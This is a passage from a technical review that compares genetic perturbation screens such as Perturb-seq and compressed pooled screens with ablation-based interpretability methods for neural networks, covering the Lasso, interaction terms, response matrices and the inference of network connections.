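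Other explanations also fit. Heads 1 and 2 might each cause 3 units of damage when removed, or heads 3 and 7 might back each other up, so that only removing both does harm. A fourth experiment can check the sparse answer by removing heads 3 and 4. The damage should be 3 if head 3 alone is responsible and 0 under either alternative.

When several heads matter, their patterns add together. Perturbing random combinations of heads is a simple way to keep different sets distinguishable. There are about 9 trillion ways to choose five heads from 1,024. If each random experiment has an even chance of ruling out each wrong set, it eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain, so roughly 43 experiments leave only the right one. Doubling the number of heads adds only five more experiments. In general, finding k large effects among n parts takes on the order of k log n experiments. Real screens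 need more because their measurements are noisy.

Nobody has to check trillions of sets one by one. The usual method, called the Lasso, finds the x that minimises

(squared prediction error) + λ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

The second term penalises effects in proportion to their size, which pushes most of the small ones to exactly zero. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The remaining term, w, depends partly on the experiment's design. Erramilli considers an experimenter who shifts a set of activations by an amount ε and divides the change in the readout by ε. The size of w is then at most

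(L/2)εd² + τ/ε + ν.

L is an upper bound on how sharply the readout curves, and d² is the average squared distance that the chosen combination moves the activations when ε is 1. τ is the measurement error before dividing by ε, and ν is the measurement error that remains afterwards. Increasing ε increases the curvature term, while decreasing it magnifies τ. The sum of these two terms is smallest when they are equal, at ε = √(2τ/(Ld²)). In a network, moving more components at once can increase d and therefore the error, whereas textbook compressed sensing usually treats noise as independent of the chosen combinations.

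### Compressed Perturb-seq

Yao, Binan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable genetic screening for regulatory circuits using compressed Perturb-seq*, applied this idea to Perturb-seq, a screen that records each perturbed cell's gene expression. They studied how human immune cells respond to lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the outer membrane of bacteria. They perturbed 598 genes, with four guides per gene and 1,000 control guides.

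In a conventional screen, most cells receive one guide, and a machine puts each cell in its own droplet, where a barcode labels its RNA. Yao and colleagues tried two ways of pooling:

- In cell-pooling, several cells with different guides share a droplet, so the readout mixes their gene expression. Yao and colleagues knocked the genes out and loaded 250,000 cells into one channel of the machine. They obtained 32,700 usable droplets, against about 4,600 from a normally loaded channel.
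- In guide-pooling, each droplet holds one cell, but the cell carries several guides. Yao and colleagues used enough virus to give cells an average of 2.5 guides, and analysed the 8,448 cells with three or more. They used knockdowns here to avoid cutting each cell's DNA in several places.

Each droplet gives thousands of expression measurements, so y becomes a large table. Yao and colleagues analysed it with "factorize-recover". This method first finds groups of genes whose expression rises and falls together, and summarises each droplet by the levels of these groups. It then uses the Lasso to estimate how each perturbation changes each group. Finally, it multiplies these estimates by each gene's weight in the groups to get the effect of every perturbation on every gene.

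The number of samples this requires grows as (q + r) log n, where r is the number of gene groups and q is the largest number of perturbations that affect any one group. Both q and r should stay small if cells regulate genes in modules. The data partly support this, since about 5 per cent of the perturbations accounted for most of the significant effects.

Yao and colleagues also ran a conventional version of each screen for comparison:

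| | Cell-pooling | Guide-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Saving over the conventional screen | About 8 times cheaper | About 3 times cheaper |
| Significant effects found | 19,909 | 5,836 |
| Correlation with the conventional estimates of these effects | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Effects with the same direction in both screens | 96% | 92% |
| Conventional data needed for equal accuracy | 5 to 6 channels per pooled channel | About 2 cells per pooled cell |

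The conventional screens found many more effects, 216,220 and 95,526, because Yao and colleagues deliberately made them larger. The correlations therefore show that the effects found by pooling were mostly right, but not that pooling found most of the effects. Some of the gain came from the analysis, since Factorize-recover also improved the estimates from conventional data, compared with older methods that analyse each gene separately.

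Guide-pooling assumes that effects add in the logarithm of expression, which is the multiplicative rule geneticists use for growth. Interactions that vary in direction partly cancel across many combinations, so they distort the estimates mainly when they tend to go in the same direction. The correlation of 0.80 suggests that the effects were additive enough to recover many of the larger ones.

Cell-pooling avoids this assumption because the perturbations are in separate cells, but the other cells in a droplet dilute each cell's response. It gained efficiency by filling more droplets, and putting more cells in each droplet did not help, but guide-pooling worked best in cells with four or more guides.

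Guide-pooling can in principle also measure interactions between genes, but 598 genes form 178,503 pairs, and no individual pair gave a significant result. Yao and colleagues combined genes into 490 groups with related functions and averaged the effects over whole programmes of gene expression. Three groups showed interactions among their own members. The conventional screen detected none, although it was much larger.

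### Pooled ablation in neural networks

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, an early use of pooled ablation in large networks, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) pooled ablations to improve predictions rather than to reduce the number of experiments. In each of 100,000 trials, they ablated a new random 5 per cent of the 22,720 convolutional filters in an image classifier. They then fitted a linear regression to the results for each image. The regressions' predictions for new random ablations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual results, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of ablating filters one at a time.

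This took over four times as many experiments as there were filters, so the method saved no experiments compared with an ordinary screen. Its advantage probably came from measuring each filter's average effect while other filters were missing, the same condition under which it had to make predictions. A single ablation measures a filter's effect while everything else is intact.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads on which particular abilities depend, using far fewer experiments than there were heads. In each experiment they set a random subset of heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on a small sample of problems. They balanced the subsets so that each head was zeroed about equally often, then used the Lasso to estimate each head's effect.

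To test the result, they removed the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects. The table gives the fall in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in percentage points, after removing heads chosen in three ways. In the repeated search, they found the most harmful head, removed it, and searched again until they had five.

| Ability | Repeated search (5,120 evaluations) | Each head ablated once (1,024 evaluations) | Pooled ablation |
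|---|---|---|---|
| Solving maths problems | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 evaluations) |
| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200 evaluations) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200 evaluations) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100 evaluations) |

Removing the heads chosen by pooled ablation lowered the average score on four general tests by less than 3 points. Pooled ablation used at most a fifth as many evaluations as ablating each head once on its own, and it worked about as well for maths and code, better for swearing and worse for rhyming. The maths figure in the table probably slightly overstates how well the method works, since the average fall over three random repeats was 40.6 points.

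The method is less reliable at identifying the exact heads. With 100 evaluations, the pooled list included only a third of the five maths heads that single ablation ranked as most important. With 300, it included just over half. Bair and colleagues attribute this to how few heads matter much. Removing only heads 16.21 and 15.13 lowered maths accuracy by 35 points, so the order of the remaining heads could easily change. Earlier research found that these two heads tend to attend to the first and second numbers in a sum, which is good evidence that the pooled screen found a real part of the mechanism. But the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the maths heads and removed most of the others, so the selected heads are necessary for maths but not sufficient.

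Erramilli tested pooling in a small transformer where every answer could be checked individually. The experiment divided the model's activations into 32 coordinates, one for each layer at each token position. Four of them accounted for 98.4 per cent of the total squared effect. A method that assumed sparsity needed 12 combinations of coordinates to estimate the effects, and its estimates explained 93.5 per cent of the variance in the results of new combinations. A method without that assumption needed 32 combinations to do as well, the same number of tests as checking each coordinate separately.

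Researchers can also compute gradients in a neural network, which they cannot do in a cell. Attribution patching uses the gradient of the readout, which is its slope with respect to each activation, to estimate every component's effect at once. These estimates are accurate only for small changes. For large interventions in the same transformer, they were too big and explained 82 per cent of the variance. Multiplying them all by the same correction factor raised this to 96 per cent, and eight trial interventions were enough to set a factor that gave 95 per cent. Pooled ablation remains useful when researchers cannot compute a gradient, for instance when the readout is a score for a finished answer.

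### Adding interactions to the equation

An additive equation cannot represent an effect that appears only when two parts change together. To include such effects, we can add a column to A for every pair of parts, containing the product of their entries. If each part is either removed or kept, the product is 1 only when the experiment removes both. With 64 parts, this adds 2,016 columns to the original 64.

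Erramilli tested this on an artificial system with four known effects, two from single components and two from pairs. Methods without pair columns explained less than half the variance in new results, even with 256 measurements. With pair columns, a sparse method needed 64 measurements for a smaller intervention and 72 for a larger one to explain at least 95 per cent of the variance and find at least 99 per cent of the interacting pairs. Testing each pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements.

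The standard rule of thumb, 4 × ln(2,080/4), gives about 25 measurements. By the same rule, a system with 1,024 components and only four important effects would need about 47, so the number of experiments need not grow much as the number of possible pairs increases. But the artificial system was an easy case, because its response contained no interactions among more than two components and its few effects belonged to exactly the components that the experiment manipulated. Real mechanisms may have many more interactions, or ones that involve more than two parts.

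Butler and colleagues extend the equation to combinations of any size with a Fourier expansion. Let f(S) be the readout when the experimenter keeps the set of parts S and ablates the rest. Then

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T),

where the sum runs over every possible set T, and |S∩T| is the number of parts that S and T have in common. The coefficient F(T) measures how much the combination T contributes to the pattern of results. For two heads in the OR and AND arrangements, with an output of 1 when present and 0 when absent, the coefficients are:

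| Set T | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| First head | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Second head | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Both heads | −1/4 | +1/4 |

The two arrangements differ only in the sign of the last coefficient and the value of the constant. With two parts, the pair coefficient is the genetic interaction I divided by −4. With more parts, it is the average of I over every combination of the other parts, divided by −4. It therefore measures how much an interaction matters on average, unlike the redundancy and synergy scores in the ten-head experiment on GPT-2 Small.

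A model with n heads has 2ⁿ coefficients, so ProxySPEX estimates only the important ones. It measures the model's output for many random subsets of heads, then trains decision trees to predict that output. A tree might split the subsets by whether they contain head A, then split each group by whether the subsets contain head B, so it can represent an interaction between A and B. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest.

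Decision trees find a combination most easily when smaller parts of it also matter. Butler and colleagues checked whether language and image models have this property. When they removed one element from an important combination, the remaining combination was also important more than 80 per cent of the time. This let ProxySPEX match an earlier method, SPEX, with about a tenth as many model runs. But the check used words and image patches, so it does not establish that attention heads interact the same way. In simulations where groups of five elements interacted but no smaller combination had any effect, the trees did poorly.

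Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to groups of 96 heads from three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured 5,000 random subsets on history questions and used the results to choose which heads to keep. The resulting models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned with an additive Lasso, whether the heads came from early, middle or late layers, so interactions evidently contained useful information. But 96 heads have only 4,560 pairs, so the experiment used more runs than needed to ablate each head and each pair once.

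For a simpler goal, pair terms may not be worth the extra evaluations. Bair and colleagues used both methods to find five heads for maths. ProxySPEX searched 96 heads with 500 evaluations, and removing the heads it chose lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. The additive method searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations, and removing its choices lowered accuracy by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original budget, so this is not a fair test of how well it can do, but it shows that an additive equation can use few evaluations to find a few heads whose removal greatly reduces accuracy.

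### Testing on held-out interventions

Adding pair terms almost always improves the fit to the experiments already done, because a more flexible equation can also fit noise. To check whether the terms are useful, researchers can fit the additive equation to some combinations of interventions and use it to predict held-out ones. If the errors are larger than measurement noise can explain, they first try a simple correction, such as rescaling every effect, and then pair terms. They keep each addition only if it improves the held-out predictions.

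Held-out combinations can also expose a false cause. In the fitting data, Erramilli gave an irrelevant component the same pattern of interventions as a causal one, so no analysis of those data could tell the two apart, but new combinations that changed only one of them could.

Erramilli (2026) applied this rule to two language models in *ObserverBench*, a set of tests for estimates that guide interventions. The GPT-2 Small test used the indirect object task and the 13 primary, backup and negative name movers. In the Qwen2.5-7B test, the model sees three pairs of items, then one item again, and has to recall its partner. Errors are the average absolute difference between predicted and measured changes, in logits.

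| | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads studied | 13 | 8 |
| Combinations used for fitting | 160 | 128 |
| Held-out combinations | 320 | 128 |
| Error of the additive equation | 0.486 | 0.121 |
| Error with pair terms | 0.395 | 0.040 |

Pair terms for interactions between the three groups of heads cut the error in GPT-2 Small by 19 per cent. In Qwen, a term for every pair of heads cut the error by two-thirds, although the additive equation was already fairly accurate given that removing all eight heads changed the readout by about 3.5 logits. In GPT-2 Small, the pair terms helped when the equation was fitted to 40 or more combinations, but not when it was fitted to 20, which gave fewer measurements than coefficients.

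Erramilli used each equation to choose a set of heads in GPT-2 Small whose removal would lower the logit difference by a chosen amount. The pair terms improved the predictions but did not reliably improve these choices, because they predicted only the average effect over many prompts. A set that lowers the difference by 1 on every prompt has the same average effect as a set that lowers it by 0 on half of them and by 2 on the rest. Fitting the equation directly to how far the result typically missed the target on individual prompts worked better, and in a later test with a target of one logit, it reduced the average miss by 18.5 per cent compared with an equation that had the same terms but predicted the average effect.

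The results also depend on which combinations are held out. In Erramilli's earlier test, including the large interaction between the primary and backup name movers improved predictions only slightly, because most combinations left some of these heads in place. Researchers can therefore use a held-out test to determine which terms they need for a particular range of interventions.

Even accurate predictions on new data may not identify the causes. In *Scalable in vivo cardiac functional genomics with compressed AAV-Perturb-seq*, Kuznetsov, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of 585 knockouts in the heart muscle cells of living mice. They then looked for a small set of knockouts whose combined effects resembled the changes in gene expression in a failing right ventricle, and found a weighted sum of 41 that had a correlation of 0.61 with those changes. The same weights gave higher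 scores to human hearts with more severe failure. But when they refitted the weights using random sets of 41 knockouts, the new scores were not significantly worse at ranking the human hearts (p = 0.109). Many different sets of genes can produce similar overall changes, so the success of one set is weak evidence that its members cause heart failure.

### Where pooling fails

The saving disappears when many parts matter, because k is then no longer small compared with n. Whether effects are sparse depends on the readout as well as the system. Almost every yeast gene matters in some screen, but a typical gene has a strong effect in very few. A pooled screen is therefore more promising for a narrow behaviour under fixed conditions than for everything a cell or model does. Factorize-recover can also miss a perturbation with unusual effects, because it describes every response through groups of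 genes that usually change together.

When parts interact strongly, the estimated effect of one part can depend on how many parts the experimenter removes at a time. Suppose two heads form an OR pair, and losing both does 1 unit of damage. Single ablations give each head an effect of 0. If a pooled screen removes each head half the time, an additive regression gives each an effect of 0.5, because removing one head does damage only when the other is also missing, which is half the time. If the screen removes each head 5 per cent of the time, the estimated effect is 0.05.

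Pooling can therefore detect backups that single ablations miss, but the effects it estimates for the same network depend on the share of heads removed. The additive equation also gives wrong predictions for individual combinations. In the screen that removes half the heads, it predicts damage of 0.25 when one head is missing and 0.75 when both are, but the actual damage is 0 and 1. Adding a pair term corrects both errors.

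Removing many parts can also push the system so far from normal that the results are a poor guide to how it usually works. Shah and colleagues found that their predictions became less accurate as they removed more of a network. In a smaller image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.74 when they ablated 10 per cent of the filters, the share used in fitting, to 0.68 when they ablated 15 per cent.

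Some heads are so important that removing just one can spoil a pooled experiment. Bair and colleagues found three "universal heads" in the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B that many abilities depend on. Removing one of them, head 1.29, lowered accuracy by 81 points on maths and 63 on code, and often made the model repeat itself. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so an experiment that removes this head gives almost no information about the maths heads it also removes. About 27 per cent of experiments will remove at least one universal head if each removes a random tenth of the heads, and about 88 per cent will if each removes half. Researchers can reduce the problem by first finding such heads and then leaving them intact.

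Kuznetsov and colleagues had a similar problem in mice. Their pilot experiment targeted five genes already linked to heart muscle disease, with enough virus to give each cell nucleus about five guides. All four chambers of the hearts became enlarged, so the cells may have been responding to a failing organ as well as to their own missing genes. For the full screen, they lowered the dose of virus so that fewer cells were affected and more of the heart stayed intact. They then selected the nuclei with the brightest fluorescent marker, which were the most likely to carry several guides, to keep many perturbations in each measured cell. The estimates were still noisy, and for two of the genes, the correlations with published knockout experiments were only 0.18 and 0.10.

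## Recording the whole internal state after each perturbation

Growth, loss and accuracy can rank parts by how much a system needs them, but they cannot distinguish two parts when removing either does equal damage for different reasons. Suppose knocking down one gene disables a cell's proteasome, knocking down another disrupts the vesicles that carry material around the cell, and each slows growth by a fifth. A growth screen would give both genes the same score, but cells with a failing proteasome make more proteasome proteins, while cells with failing vesicle transport increase expression of the genes for making cholesterol. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) could detect both responses in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* because they measured gene expression across the whole genome.

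Two ablations can also raise a language model's loss by the same amount for different reasons. One may do so mostly by deletion and the other mostly by spoofing, in which case the activations in the later layers would differ.

### Perturb-seq step by step

Dixit and colleagues used an early form of Perturb-seq, the screen that records each perturbed cell's gene expression, on 24 transcription factors in immune cells, according to *CRISPRing through time*. The version that Replogle and colleagues used works as follows:

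1. The researchers build a library of viruses. Each virus carries two guides against the same gene, and 5 per cent of the library carries non-targeting guides as controls.
2. They infect the cells. Most cells should receive guides for only one gene, because several would confuse the link between guide and response, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *High‐Content CRISPR Screening*. Replogle and colleagues discarded cells with guides for different genes.
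3. The cells contain the enzyme for CRISPR interference, which knocks down the targeted gene.
4. Six to eight days later, a machine encloses single cells in droplets and attaches a barcode to each cell's RNA, including its guides.
5. Sequencing then reveals which gene the guides targeted in each cell and how strongly the cell expressed its other genes.
6. For each targeted gene, the researchers average the cells that received its guides, compare them with the control cells, and scale the differences by how much the controls vary. The resulting list of changes is the gene's response profile.

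Sequencing all the cells together would give the average but hide the differences between them. For example, cells need the gene *TTK* to distribute their chromosomes correctly when they divide. After *TTK* knockdown, 61 of 80 retinal cells had abnormal chromosomes, compared with 2 per cent of unperturbed cells. The chromosomes gained or lost varied from cell to cell, so an average would describe few of them well.

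### Sorting genes by response profile

Replogle and colleagues' main screen used K562, a line of human leukaemia cells, and targeted 9,866 genes, including nearly all those the cells express. Two smaller screens covered about 2,000 mostly essential genes in K562 and in RPE1, a non-cancerous line of retinal cells. The three screens produced usable data from more than 2.5 million cells, typically over 100 for each gene. In K562, the median knockdown removed 85.5 per cent of the targeted gene's RNA.

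About 31 per cent of the knockdowns in the main screen measurably changed the cells' overall expression, compared with 1.9 per cent of the controls. In 771 cases a knockdown changed expression but had a negligible effect on growth, so a growth screen would have missed these genes.

To find genes with related functions, Replogle and colleagues took the 1,973 knockdowns with strong effects and calculated the correlation between every pair of response profiles. Correlation ignores the overall size of a response, so the profiles (2, −1, 3) and (4, −2, 6) have a correlation of 1 even though the second response is twice as strong. Pairs of genes whose proteins belong to the same complex had a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs. This method still infers related function from association, but the association is between the effects of interventions.

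The profiles fell into 64 clusters, many of which contained genes with no known function. Replogle and colleagues picked ten poorly understood genes whose profiles resembled those of genes needed for one of the ribosome's two subunits. When they knocked down each of the ten in a separate experiment, nine of the knockdowns disrupted production of the predicted subunit. Another poorly understood gene, *C7orf26*, clustered with three members of Integrator, a large complex that helps process RNA. Laboratory tests then showed that its protein forms a stable complex with those three members. Most of the evidence for these genes' functions came from the follow-up experiments, which tested hypotheses suggested by the clustering.

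A few well-chosen measurements can distinguish perturbations better than thousands dominated by one shared response. Damage to almost any part of the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, triggers much the same stress response in the genes of the cell's nucleus. A classifier correctly identified the faulty mitochondrial complex 25 per cent of the time from the nuclear genes and 64 per cent of the time from the mitochondria's own genes, only 13 of which code for proteins. From these 13, Replogle and colleagues noticed that losing the gene *TMEM242* resembled losing ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main energy carrier, and they confirmed that losing *TMEM242* reduces respiration.

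Response profiles also depend on the cell line. Profiles for the same knockdown had a median correlation of 0.23 between K562 and RPE1, compared with 0.50 between the two K562 screens. Most genes had only one pair of guides, so the screen provided no test of whether independent guides agreed. About 7.5 per cent of the perturbations also knocked down a neighbouring gene.

### The response matrix of a neural network

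The equivalent for a neural network is a matrix R, whose entry in row i and column j is

R(i, j) = average over inputs of [activation of j with i ablated − normal activation of j].

Row i is the response profile of component i, and column j lists everything that affects component j. In the earlier example, where B equals 2A and C equals A + 3B, suppose A is normally 1. Zero ablation then gives this matrix:

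| Ablated | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | −7 |
| B | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −7 |

In a transformer run on fixed text, the entries for layers before the perturbed one are always zero, because a layer cannot affect earlier layers. The entries are total effects, so the −7 in the first row includes A's effect through B. The matrix therefore does not yet show which components affect each other directly.

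Recording the whole internal state after a perturbation is much easier in a neural network than in a cell. Running a model already computes every activation, so recording them adds little work, while the cost of sequencing is the main limit on Perturb-seq. Researchers can also run the same input with and without the ablation, so each input serves as its own control, whereas biologists have to compare perturbed cells with different, unperturbed ones.

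Averaging can mislead in neural networks, as it can in cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) warns that removing the same feature may push the output in different directions on different prompts. These effects could cancel out when averaged, so the results for individual inputs are worth keeping.

### Tracing features in Geneformer and scGPT

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) filled in part of such a matrix for Geneformer and for scGPT, another transformer trained on single-cell data. The components were sparse autoencoder features, 4,608 per layer in Geneformer and 2,048 in scGPT. Many had labels, such as "DNA repair", drawn from biological databases based on the genes that activate them.

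For each chosen feature, Kendiukhov ran data from 200 cells through the model with and without the feature. To keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error out of the model, Kendiukhov reconstructed the activations twice, once with the feature and once with it set to zero, and added only the difference between the two reconstructions to the original activations. Kendiukhov then measured the change in every feature of the later layers.

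The study summarises the changes in each later feature by

d = average change / standard deviation of the change.

Kendiukhov drew an edge from one feature to another if d was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change had the same direction in more than 70 per cent of cells. The main run ablated 120 Geneformer features, 30 in each of four layers, and produced 52,116 edges. Four runs with different combinations of model, autoencoder and cells produced 96,892 edges in under 15 hours. The exact totals are uncertain because the main run's counts for the separate layers add up to 164,872 rather than 52,116.

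In the main run, 80 per cent of the edges were negative, meaning that ablating the first feature lowered the second. For example, ablating a DNA repair feature in the first layer lowered a DNA damage response feature in the next (d = −1.87). Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory, but a geneticist would say that the first feature activates the second, because the second depends on it.

Of the edges between labelled features, 52.9 per cent joined features that shared at least one label. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance but gives no figure for random pairs. Random pairs might often share a label too, because the ablated features were the ones with the richest labels and some pairs shared more than 100 labels.

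Another check provides only weak evidence for the methods. Of the affected features, 91 to 95 per cent were also on a list of features that tend to be active together with features in the earlier layer, which Kendiukhov takes as validation of both methods. But the list contained 89 to 95 per cent of all features in each layer, so a random selection would have overlapped with it almost as much.

Kendiukhov also compared the edges with Replogle and colleagues' measurements in real cells. Across 282,250 pairs of genes, the edges predicted the right direction of change 56.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and their rank correlation with the size of the change was only 0.038. This comparison tests whether the models' connections resemble a cell's, not whether the tracing describes the models correctly. The results suggest that Geneformer and scGPT don't reliably show which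 genes regulate which.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 features that were active often enough in layer 5 of Geneformer and recorded three later layers. This produced 1,393,850 edges. Of the 20 features with the most edges, eight had no biological label, so the first study, which selected well-labelled features, would have excluded them.

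The larger study used only 20 cells. If a feature's changes were normally distributed around zero, d would pass the threshold by chance about 4 per cent of the time, although the rule about direction would remove some of these cases. The edges make up about 2.5 per cent of the 56 million pairs tested, so chance could account for a substantial share of them. It probably doesn't account for all of them, because chance alone should produce similar numbers in each layer, and the count fell from 694,646 in layer 6 to 255,823 in layer 17.

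Neither study describes a control that replaces the ablation with an equally large but arbitrary change. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses such a control in language models. It pairs each feature with another that is in the same layer, is active at the same point in the text, and writes a vector of nearly the same length. Removing the chosen features typically changed the model's output probabilities far more than removing their partners did.

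### How much exists for language models

No published study appears to have measured a full response matrix for the features of a language model. Most feature ablations still measure the effect on the model's output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single token in six models. Deleting one of these features significantly lowered the score of its token in 178 of the 208 combinations they tested. They also found that deletions in early layers disrupt the layers that follow, while deletions in late layers change the output directly. This result is much coarser than a response profile for each feature.

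*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) comes closer, effectively providing one row of the matrix. The experimenters removed a set of 20 directions that a group of heads uses to pass on information about position, then recorded how the attention pattern of every later head changed. The change was concentrated in the next layer and faded with depth. McGrath and colleagues' work on the Hydra effect measured how later layers respond when an earlier one is removed, but a whole layer is a very large component to perturb.

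Other researchers calculate connections instead of measuring responses. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents software for finding circuits of features, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The software computes the direct effect of each active feature on every other, and researchers can check the result by intervening on the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) derives a map of connections between attention heads from the model's weights and tests the map with ablations.

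Computing time does not explain the gap, at least for heads. Filling in the matrix for Llama-3.1-8B would take one ablation per head, or about half an hour at the speed Butler and colleagues reported. Features would take longer because a model can have millions of them.

### Predicting perturbations that nobody has tried

Even a complete response matrix would only be a record of experiments. Someone who understands the system should be able to predict some rows of the matrix from others, or predict what happens when two parts are missing. Biologists have tested models of the cell this way, with disappointing results.

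*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested how well seven deep learning models predict the effects of gene perturbations. Five, including Geneformer and scGPT, were foundation models, which learn from the gene expression of millions of cells before researchers adapt them to particular tasks. Geneformer and two other foundation models were not designed for this prediction task.

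The first test used an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline simply calculates

expression(A and B) = expression(A) + expression(B) − expression(control),

where expression is on a logarithmic scale. It uses no data from pairs, yet it had a lower average error than every one of the models.

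An additive baseline cannot predict genetic interactions, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested these separately. They identified 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the models predicted them better than a baseline that always predicts normal expression. If genes A and B each raise a third gene's expression by 1, the additive expectation is an increase of 2, so predicting no change amounts to predicting that the two effects dampen each other. This makes the baseline harder to beat, because dampening was almost four times as common in the data as its opposite.

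For single genes whose perturbations were not in the training data, the baseline was the average expression across all training perturbations, and no deep model consistently beat it. The most accurate method was a linear model also trained on perturbations in another cell line. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary single-cell data helped only a little, as one would expect if observing correlations is a poor substitute for intervening.

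### Shared shifts and inflated scores

The average response is hard to beat as a prediction because many perturbations change cells in the same way. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the RPE1 data from the Replogle screen, 46 per cent of perturbed cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25 per cent of control cells. Many of the knockdowns damage chromosomes, and RPE1 cells stop dividing in response. A model can therefore score well by predicting this response for every knockdown.

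Suppose every perturbation shifts four genes by (4, −4, 0, 0), and one particular knockdown adds (0, 0, 1, −1), so its full response is (4, −4, 1, −1). A model that predicts only the shared shift for every knockdown achieves a correlation of 0.97 with this response, although it has learned nothing specific to the knocked-down gene. If the researcher subtracts the shared shift from both the prediction and the response before comparing them, the prediction becomes zero for all four genes.

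Viñas Torné and colleagues compared scGPT and two other models with the average response on ten datasets. The average correlated best with the changes in gene expression on all ten. On the 20 genes that changed most, however, scGPT did best in three datasets where the shared shift was relatively weak. When Viñas Torné and colleagues scored only the differences between perturbations, some models partly recovered the effects of perturbing groups of genes with related functions. The models had therefore learned something, but much less than the usual scores implied.

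Li, You and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, which tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures of success. Predicted and actual expression correlated above 0.95 in most datasets, and weak perturbations seemed the easiest to predict because they barely changed the cells. When Li and colleagues scored the predicted changes in expression instead, strong perturbations were easier. PerturbNet, a deep model not in the 2025 comparison, was the best at identifying which genes change, both for unseen genes and for unseen pairs. But no method worked consistently in new cell types, and the foundation models' predictions were too close to the average.

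The poor results of 2025 therefore do not apply to every deep model or every measure, but they still describe foundation models fairly well. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026), notes that these models often do no better than simpler methods on other tasks too.

### Baselines for explanations of a network

Interpretability researchers can take the same baselines directly from a response matrix. If they have an account of how a network works, they can use it to predict how component j will respond to a held-out ablation, and compare the error with that of three simple predictions:

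- Component j does not change.
- Component j changes by its average response to the other ablations, which is the mean of column j.
- When the experimenter ablates i and k together, component j changes by R(i, j) + R(k, j).

The average matters because networks also have shifts that many perturbations share. An explanation of the weight row in GENERator that predicted the drop in G and C would have seemed successful, but the average response to equally severe damage would have predicted the same drop.

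Even a very simple baseline can achieve an impressive score. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) predicted how far 303 feature ablations would shift the output probabilities of Pythia-410M, a small language model, before measuring the shifts. The prediction was

½ Δhᵀ G Δh,

where Δh is the change that the ablation makes to the layer's activations and G describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in each direction. Its rank correlation with the measured shifts was 0.997. Ranking the ablations by how active each feature was before its removal gave 0.896. A correlation of 0.9 from some more elaborate theory would thus have added almost nothing, whereas the formula clearly did. It predicts only the overall size of the shift in the output, however, and not which internal components change.

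In a larger study of Geneformer, which is a harder case, Kendiukhov ablated features in groups of three and recorded the effects on features in layer 17. For features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect averaged 59 per cent of the sum of the separate effects. The additive baseline is therefore far too high, but multiplying it by 0.59 would correct most of the error on average. A theory of how these features work together would have to predict the effects of new triplets more accurately than this scaled baseline does.

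## Inferring direct connections

A response matrix records total effects, but a wiring diagram has to show which parts act on each other directly. Biologists cannot see a cell's wiring, so they infer it from measurements. Interpretability researchers can read every weight in a network but still have to find out which connections matter for a particular behaviour.

### Predicting each gene from the others

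The simplest method links two genes whenever their expression is strongly correlated. Such a link has no direction and may reflect a confounder. Regression reduces confounding by including all the genes at once. *Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods* (Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues, 2010) introduced GENIE3, a well-known method of this kind. For each gene, GENIE3 trains many decision trees to predict that gene's expression from the expression of all the others, then scores each of the others by how much it improves the predictions. Pooling the scores gives a ranked list of possible directed links. As *dynGENIE3* explains, the method assumes that only a gene's direct regulators help to predict its expression.

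That assumption fails even in a simple system. Suppose each unit of A raises B by 2, each unit of B raises C by 3, and each unit of A also lowers C directly by 1. Each part also has independent random variation with a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of C is 3B − A, which matches the direct effects on C. But the best linear prediction of B is 0.5A + 0.3C, although C has no effect on B. C helps predict B because B influences C, so the regression wrongly infers a connection from C to B.

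### Using interventions to find directions

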